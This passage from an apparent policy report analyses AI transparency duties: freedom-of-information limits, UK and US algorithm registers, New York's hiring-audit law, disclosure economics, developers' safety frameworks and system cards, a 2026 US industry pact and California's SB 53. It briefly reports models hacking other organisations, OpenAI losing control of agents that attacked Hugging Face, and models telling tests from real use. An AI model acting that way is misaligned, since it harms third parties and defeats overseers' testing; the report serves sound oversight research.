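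Publication projects may also take staff and attention away from requests. Mabillard and colleagues discuss this risk, but add that digital records could make requests easier to answer. There is little sign in the American figures that publishing more has so far reduced the pressure on freedom-of-information offices. These offices reported 115% more proactive disclosures in the 2025 financial year, but both requests and the backlog grew. However, agencies' counts of their disclosures are unreliable, and the newly published records may not be the ones people were requesting.

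Those who favor routine publication and those who defend the right to request records have different kinds of request in mind. Routine publication suits an inspection report that many companies want. It is much less likely to produce the email in which a manager overruled the inspector, because the people deciding what to publish may be the ones it embarrasses. So the case for publishing more is strong where demand is predictable, but it doesn't justify removing the right to ask.

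### Knowing what to ask for

GIJN notes that a successful requester needs to be specific about the information and know which body holds it. This is a serious limit for safety, because the most important information may concern an event, such as a near miss, that outsiders have never heard of. GIJN lists disclosures about police failures in the Hillsborough stadium disaster among the successes linked to freedom of information, though it cautions that the exact role of requests in such cases is often unclear. In that case, everyone already knew when and where the disaster had happened and which police force was responsible.

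Officials may reject a broad request, such as one for every safety incident in the past year, as too vague, and requests that cover many records take longer to answer. About a quarter of the requests that American agencies class as complex took more than 100 days. For an AI system, the requester would also have to guess that the developer had told a public body about an incident, since freedom-of-information laws usually don't cover the company itself.

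Publication can make it easier to guess which records to request, even when it reveals very little. If a hospital posts a numbered list of its incident reports, a reader can see that report 14 exists and ask for it.

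## Do publication duties work for AI used by governments and employers?

Publication duties have put thousands of AI systems on public record, but outsiders can rarely tell how many are missing. Britain and the United States require government bodies to publish details of the AI they use, and New York City requires employers to publish bias tests of their hiring software. The organisation using the AI is usually the first to decide whether the duty applies. An employer that has posted no bias tests may be breaking the law or may have none to post.

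### Britain's algorithm records

The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template explaining how an algorithmic tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions about citizens, and the record goes into a public repository. OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* illustrates the need for the standard with the exam controversy of 2020, when an algorithm that estimated grades during the pandemic favoured private school students. Those students could see their grades, but people may never find out that an algorithm has picked out their benefit claim for checking.

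The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. According to the OECD article, the requirement took effect in 2025 and also covers arm's-length bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers. The *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part.

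The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool it had identified in departments by March that year. It met the target, and by April 2026 the repository held 125 records. But the target left out tools not identified by March, as well as the departments' arm's-length bodies, which the requirement covers. Departments can also withhold information that might endanger safety, hinder law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people game a tool. These exemptions probably matter most in policing and fraud detection, where a mistaken decision can do serious harm.

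A count of published records can't show how many tools the departments overlooked. For that, someone needs a separate list to compare them with.

### US federal inventories

A December 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, with the first due by March 2022. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for these inventories in autumn 2022. They found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies that the order might cover, but the order did not say whether an agency without any AI had to publish an empty one.

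To find out which agencies had no such excuse, the researchers used an earlier survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The survey had identified agencies already using or trying out machine learning by 2019.

| Agencies checked in late 2022 | Number | No inventory found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
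| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those with known AI uses | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The 47% figure is the best measure of non-compliance, because these agencies almost certainly had something to report.

The inventories that agencies did publish also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection uses a facial recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service to check people entering and leaving the country. The agency had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a website about it, but the system was missing from its parent department's inventory. The Department of Housing and Urban Development stated that it had no relevant AI uses, although the earlier survey had found at least one. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, but a different office had boasted in 2020 of more than 60 AI projects.

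GAO reviewed the inventory entries for the 2022 financial year and found that five agencies gave complete information about each use, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out whether a system was in development or in use. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The customs case fits this explanation, since the agency had built a website about its facial recognition system and so was probably not trying to hide it. The order's definition of AI was so broad that agencies had to work out for themselves what to count. One scientific agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, accounted for 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 listed uses.

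Congress has since written the duty into law, and the inventories have grown. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the inventory published in April 2026 covers 56 agencies and lists 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024. Agencies may be using more AI, reporting more of what they use, or both. Another independent survey could help show which, as the earlier one did in 2022. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* still calls for better inventories.

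### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers as well as city agencies. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

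The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

Few employers have posted anything. In the law's first months, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, identified results from only five companies, some through tips from lawyers and auditors. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger search in autumn 2023, in which 155 Cornell University students checked the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey turned up bias audits from 18 employers (5%)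 and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 had posted both.

These figures may be too low. Employers can send the notice directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. Audits were also hard to find, with some linked in website footers and others placed among privacy notices and diversity reports. Job applicants are unlikely to search harder than the students, though, who were trained and had half an hour to spend. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but many of these are also hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

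### Employers that decide the law doesn't apply

A New York employer that publishes no audit may still be following the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same software to score applicants. One bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview, so it must publish an audit. The other reverses the weights, so it doesn't have to publish one. Applicants can't see the weights, and each employer describes its own hiring process.

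Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit but can't tell whether the law required one. The employer might not use software the law covers, might never have heard of the law, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

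In the follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that replied relied on this discretion, saying that the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law can change what a company does without making it publish anything. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

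The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for a companion study, that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though other researchers had saved a copy. The employer may have removed it because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

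Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit result private. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A federal discrimination case can cost far more, and the published audit could serve as evidence in it. A lawyer might therefore advise a client that breaking the publication law carries less financial risk than complying. The evidence that employers do this is circumstantial, but the auditors' accounts make it hard to dismiss.

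### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law. The auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's helpline, to report problems with hiring software. In 75% of the test calls, the complaint never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not tried to find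 out why.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and public posting. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

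The 17 are only potential violations, and they don't cover employers that had posted no audit. DCWP took its 32 names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. It was therefore checking companies that had already accepted that the law applied to them, or at least acted as if it did.

Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller disagreed and found that the department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. The auditors suggested that the department start with federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that named a software vendor or an employer using its tools.

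DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because most of the test complaints never reached it and it had hardly looked anywhere else. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for unreported violations, or fully investigate the violations the auditors had found. More usefully, it agreed to interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and read system documents, which could test an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its software.

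Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 DCWP had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own AI, because it relies on agencies to report the tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

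### What applies to frontier developers

Frontier developers are much easier to identify than New York employers that use hiring software, because there are few of them and overseers know most of their names. It is harder to find out which models each company has and what it does with them internally.

A duty to publish dangerous test results would have the same null compliance problem if each developer decided which results were dangerous enough to publish. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that a publication rule specify who must comply, which systems it covers and how to interpret a missing report. Wright and colleagues would define a hiring tool by what it produces, such as a score or ranking, rather than by how much an employer says it relies on the result. They also suggest that employers file audits in a common format in one repository. For frontier AI, a law could require developers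 to report on every model above a fixed size, even when they have found nothing alarming. A missing report would then be a breach that a regulator could act on, as long as the regulator knew the model existed.

Developers may also have an incentive to withhold bad results, as employers do with bad audits. A result showing that a model can help with a cyberattack could become evidence in a lawsuit or a reason for a regulator to intervene. If publishing is likely to hurt a developer more than the penalty for staying silent, the public record will probably make its models look safer than they are.

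The methods that exposed gaps in the published record would work less well for unreleased models. Lawrence and colleagues knew that the customs inventory was incomplete because the agency had described its facial recognition system elsewhere. New York's auditors could recheck 32 bias audits because the companies had put them online. For an unreleased model, there may be no public document to compare with the developer's report.

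Publication duties can start before a system is in use. The latest US inventory includes AI at all stages of development, and only 1,818 of its 3,611 entries had reached a pilot or full deployment. But the 2020 order exempted AI research and development, where some of the most serious frontier risks could first appear. An agency can list a tax chatbot by its purpose long before launch, but a frontier developer may not know what a new model can do until it has trained and tested the model, and by then staff may already be using it.

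## What do AI developers disclose voluntarily, and why do they leave things out?

AI developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, system cards and some of their test results, but they often leave out what an overseer would need to check them. One reason these gaps persist is that outsiders often don't know whether a company has anything to disclose, so they may not assume the worst when it leaves something out. According to a well-known argument in economics, that assumption would push companies to fill the gaps voluntarily.

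### Why silence should look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose every AI developer runs the same safety test and gets a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for safer models. All scores are equally likely, and the public knows that every developer has one. If no developer published its score, people would assume that each model had the average score, 0.5. Any developer that had scored higher would then gain by publishing.

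People would realise that the developers that still hadn't published had scored below 0.5, and would lower their estimate of those scores to 0.25. A developer with a score of 0.4 would then look better if it published. The estimate would keep falling until every developer had published, except perhaps one that scored zero and had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI safety, governments wouldn't need disclosure laws, because each developer would publish to avoid being mistaken for a worse one.

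### Why silence may mean nothing

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains how unravelling can stop early. A company may be silent because it has no information, which it usually can't prove. To outsiders, a developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon looks the same as one that ran the test and withheld an alarming result.

Say the public believes that a developer has a score with probability p. A developer with a score publishes it only if the score is higher than the value people put on silence, which we can call t. Some silent developers have no score. This happens with probability 1 − p, and their models are worth 0.5 on average. Others are hiding a score below t. This happens with probability p·t, and their models are worth t/2 on average. People who understand all this will value silence at the weighted average of the two:

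t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives the quadratic equation p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is:

t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p

| Chance that the developer has a score (p) | It hides any score below (t) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When p is 50%, most silent developers have nothing to publish, so people don't assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad score. A developer with a score of 0.3 can therefore benefit from keeping quiet. When p is 99%, people rightly suspect almost every silent developer of hiding a bad score, and only those with very bad scores still prefer silence. If p reaches 100%, t falls to zero and Grossman and Milgrom's result holds again.

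A law that made the test compulsory would therefore put pressure on developers to publish their results, even if it didn't require publication. But the public would have to know which models the law covered and when each test was due, or a developer could hide a bad result by claiming the test wasn't finished. Even if 90% of developers had run the test, the worst 24% of their scores would still go unpublished, and those are the ones an overseer most needs to see.

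The calculation assumes that publishing is free, that developers may stay silent but never lie, and that chance determines whether a developer has a score. A real developer can skip a test it expects to go badly, or run ten tests and publish the best three. Readers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people were too trusting of silence, so players with bad news often withheld it.

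A developer can also publish a misleading test score in good faith. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability and produce a reassuring result.

### How much do developers publish?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the broadest picture of what developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed the index to cover 100 aspects of transparency, from how a company builds its model to how people use it. A company gets a point for each aspect on which it discloses enough.

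| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The drop in 2025 probably exaggerates any decline in openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last with 14 points each. But the tougher criteria and new companies may not explain the whole drop, since the second and third highest scores were also lower than in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

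How researchers collect the information may also affect the scores. In 2025, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that doesn't take part could lose points for information it would have given in its own report.

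IBM's 95 points show that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers, but few others seem to feel much pressure to follow. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. In the unravelling argument, an above-average company publishes to stand out, which forces the next to do the same. That won't happen if customers and investors are content with a middling score. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

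The index is also a poor guide to severe risks. A company can earn points by describing its training data and distribution policies, but an overseer may still not know whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

### What do safety frameworks promise?

Safety frameworks cover the severe risks directly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one by the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. The eight that hadn't included IBM, which had the highest transparency score.

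*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades all 12 companies' frameworks. Its graders, from the research organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company says how much risk it will accept and who can stop a release. The graders published a score, the relevant quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the basis for each grade.

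Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. To see what was achievable, the graders also took the best score that any company had earned on each criterion and combined them into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
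| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, such as setting limits | 17% | 39% |

These marks are low, but the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents, and some of the methods the graders looked for may not exist yet for AI. The graders scored only what companies had written, so a company could be doing more or less than its framework promises.

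*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows what the frameworks leave vague. No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies say that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Outsiders can't catch a company breaking a promise like that, because a developer that releases a model with a worrying test result can say it considered pausing and decided against it.

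Several companies also judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with competitors' models. If one company released a dangerous model, the others could argue that releasing a similar one added little risk.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and the graders found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Some changes may be sensible, since developers are still learning what the risks are, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones are unless developers list their changes and explain them. California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them for breaking their own rules.

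### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments and gives credit only for conduct that the companies had made public.

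OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The zeros are hard to interpret. A company might have excellent security and say nothing about it, or it might have done very little. This is Dye's problem again, and here the company has a legitimate reason for keeping quiet, since details could help attackers. Still, it could have an outside auditor confirm that it meets a named security standard without revealing those details.

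The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. The weakness is that each company decides for itself when these exceptions apply, much as New York employers decide whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

### Late and missing system cards

System cards are probably the most useful documents that developers routinely publish, because they describe a particular model and report its test results. One of the White House commitments was to publish such a report for every significant new model. In spring and summer 2025, three leading developers each released a model without one.

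Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it on 16 April. Google had described the March release as experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card (a similar document), on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

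These cases show how a developer can keep a promise as it chooses to interpret it, by deciding that a model is too experimental or not advanced enough to need a report. They don't show how often developers are late. OpenAI's explanation may well have been right, since it already had more capable models. But outsiders couldn't check this, because the test results that would have settled the question were the kind that belong in a system card.

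A late card is also less useful. Researchers can still learn from it, but they can't use it to object to the release, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model has already had time to try. Until the card is published, readers can't tell whether the developer is still writing up good results or arguing internally about bad ones.

### The American pact of autumn 2026

In 2026 the US government tried to strengthen voluntary oversight. President Trump signed an executive order in June that asked developers to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Negotiations with developers followed in July (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*), and the administration finalised a testing framework in August. But the administration had still not published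 the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders couldn't check whether a developer was following the framework because they didn't know what was in it.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The pact came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. It is less than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and Microsoft did not sign it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the pact's basic principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

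Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. The company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses these safeguards. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

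This could improve safety inside the companies, several of which had no such arrangements in writing. In the SaferAI grading, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. But none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the reports or send them to the government, so an auditor could find that a company's monitoring had failed without anyone having to tell people outside the company.

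The companies face no stated penalty for breaking the pact, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short. But *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the government had announced no enforcement mechanism. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

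Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the pact as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions unanswered. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, doubts that self-regulation will solve the problem but thinks companies can't simply dismiss such a code while calls for regulation are growing. According to the pact's last paragraph, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

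Dye's model suggests one way the pact could help outsiders even without a duty to publish. All six companies have said publicly that they will monitor their models' capabilities and bring in an outside evaluator. They can no longer plausibly claim to have no results, so silence should now look worse. The effect will be weak unless people also know when each assessment is due and which models it covers.

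An industry testing body might have a stronger effect. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. If the body tested every model on a known date, a developer couldn't avoid a bad score by skipping the test, but it could still hide one if the body kept its results private.

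Developers have continued to sign broader pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. In September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for compulsory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

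### Disclosures that no rule required

Developers have published much that they could have withheld. Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit and before any law required one. It scored 75% on a criterion where the median was zero, because it described in some detail an executive responsible for risk. Seven companies filled in the transparency index's forms knowing that Stanford would publish their scores and rank them.

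Some of these disclosures were bad news. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that cared only about looking safe would have had a reason to hide this. But each company could announce its safeguards along with the risk, which probably made the news easier to publish. A developer with a similar finding but no safeguards ready would be under much more pressure to keep quiet.

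The hacking admissions of 2026 were more damaging to the companies that made them. Those companies may also have had less choice about disclosing, because the victim of a break-in can discover it and go public first.

### Do the developers' reasons explain the gaps?

Developers usually say they withhold information to protect their security, keep trade secrets or prevent misuse. All of these can be good reasons. A detailed report on a biological weapons test, for example, might teach a reader something dangerous, and competitors could learn a lot from a description of the training data.

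Even a fairly small loss from publishing can lead developers to withhold many scores. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows this by dropping the assumption that those who publish lose nothing by it. In the safety test example, this means everyone knows that the developer has a score, but publishing it would reveal secrets worth c to the developer. If developers hide every score below t, people will value silence at t/2. A developer with a score of exactly t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, which are equal when t = 2c. So a loss of 0.1 is enough to hide every score below 0.2. A silent developer might have an awful score, or a mediocre one that wasn't worth the loss from publishing.

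But developers can often avoid the security and misuse risks of disclosure. A developer can publish the result of a weapons test without the questions and answers. It can also give the full report to a government testing institute in confidence, as the Seoul commitments suggest for information too sensitive to publish. Neither risk is a good reason to hide that a test took place or when it ended, and those two facts would most reduce the doubt in Dye's model.

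The framework grades are also evidence against trade secrecy as a general explanation for what developers leave out. For each practice in the imaginary framework that scored 54%, at least one company had already publicly committed to it, so most of its competitors could presumably do the same without ruin. Some would find this harder than others, and IBM can be open about its models partly because it isn't racing to build the most capable ones. But the gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where companies have the least to protect, since a rival gains almost nothing by learning, for example, who can veto a release.

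Many companies may have left out these details because they had nothing to describe. If a company's framework doesn't mention an executive in charge of risk, the company probably doesn't have one. If each company had to publish whether it has one, readers wouldn't have to guess.

Lack of time is a more likely reason for the missing lists of changes, and for a system card that appears in full three weeks late. Developers are competing to release models quickly, and a voluntary report is easy to postpone. Secrecy can't explain these gaps either, because the old and new versions of a framework are both public and the full system card is eventually published too.

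Companies also stay silent for reasons they seldom state, such as avoiding embarrassment and lawsuits. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. A short statement that the company had not acted on employees' concerns would have given little help to a hacker or a competitor, but it would have been very useful to an overseer and to a lawyer suing the company.

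## What do the new frontier AI laws require, and what have they produced?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers publish some safety information and give other information to officials in confidence. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers publish safety frameworks and system cards under it, but outsiders can't see what the companies have told the state, and California doesn't have to produce an anonymous summary until 2027.

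### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would have only the lighter ones.

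A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the threshold for danger. The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When frameworks were voluntary, developers often left out the justification.

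Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the day they release it. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

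The deadline should make late system cards rarer. A delay like the one before Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would now probably be illegal for a model above the computing threshold. But the law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might argue that an "experimental" release qualifies. A company never needs a transparency report for a model it uses only internally.

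Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must tell readers what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

### Which incidents developers must report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes. The law recognises four kinds:

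| Event | When the developer must report it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to model weights | If this results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | If harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | If this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

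A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

These definitions leave out a lot. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft. It probably wouldn't have to report a cyberattack by an AI agent that caused $900 million in losses and injured nobody, either. Only the deception category clearly covers near misses, and it depends on the developer's view of whether the risk has materially increased.

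According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written two days before the session's final votes were due, legislators narrowed the definition in response to opponents by limiting some categories to events that "actually result in harm". The same round of amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

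The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents in July 2026 until Hugging Face, the company they were attacking, told it days later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but California's Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports and "may" review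 the public's.

### Confidential filings and the public-records exemption

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the law's main source of information about unreleased models. They are due every three months unless the developer sets a different "reasonable" schedule by writing to the Office. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses this risk.

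The final law makes these assessments confidential and requires the Office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier draft would have made them public.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public has no right to request them from the state. The Legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a weakness the developer hasn't fixed, but the exemption has no end date, so it also covers reports about weaknesses fixed years ago, for which the reason is much weaker.

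The exemption also covers whole documents, so a requester has no right even to the date of an incident or the developer's name. A request for the Office's procedures for sorting reports might succeed, since those aren't exempt.

Officials can share the incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. Starting in 2027, the Office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that the Office may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous. If the first report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none happened, developers failed to notice them, or developers decided they fell below the threshold.

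### Whistleblowers and fines

Employees could tell the state what their company leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and brief directors quarterly.

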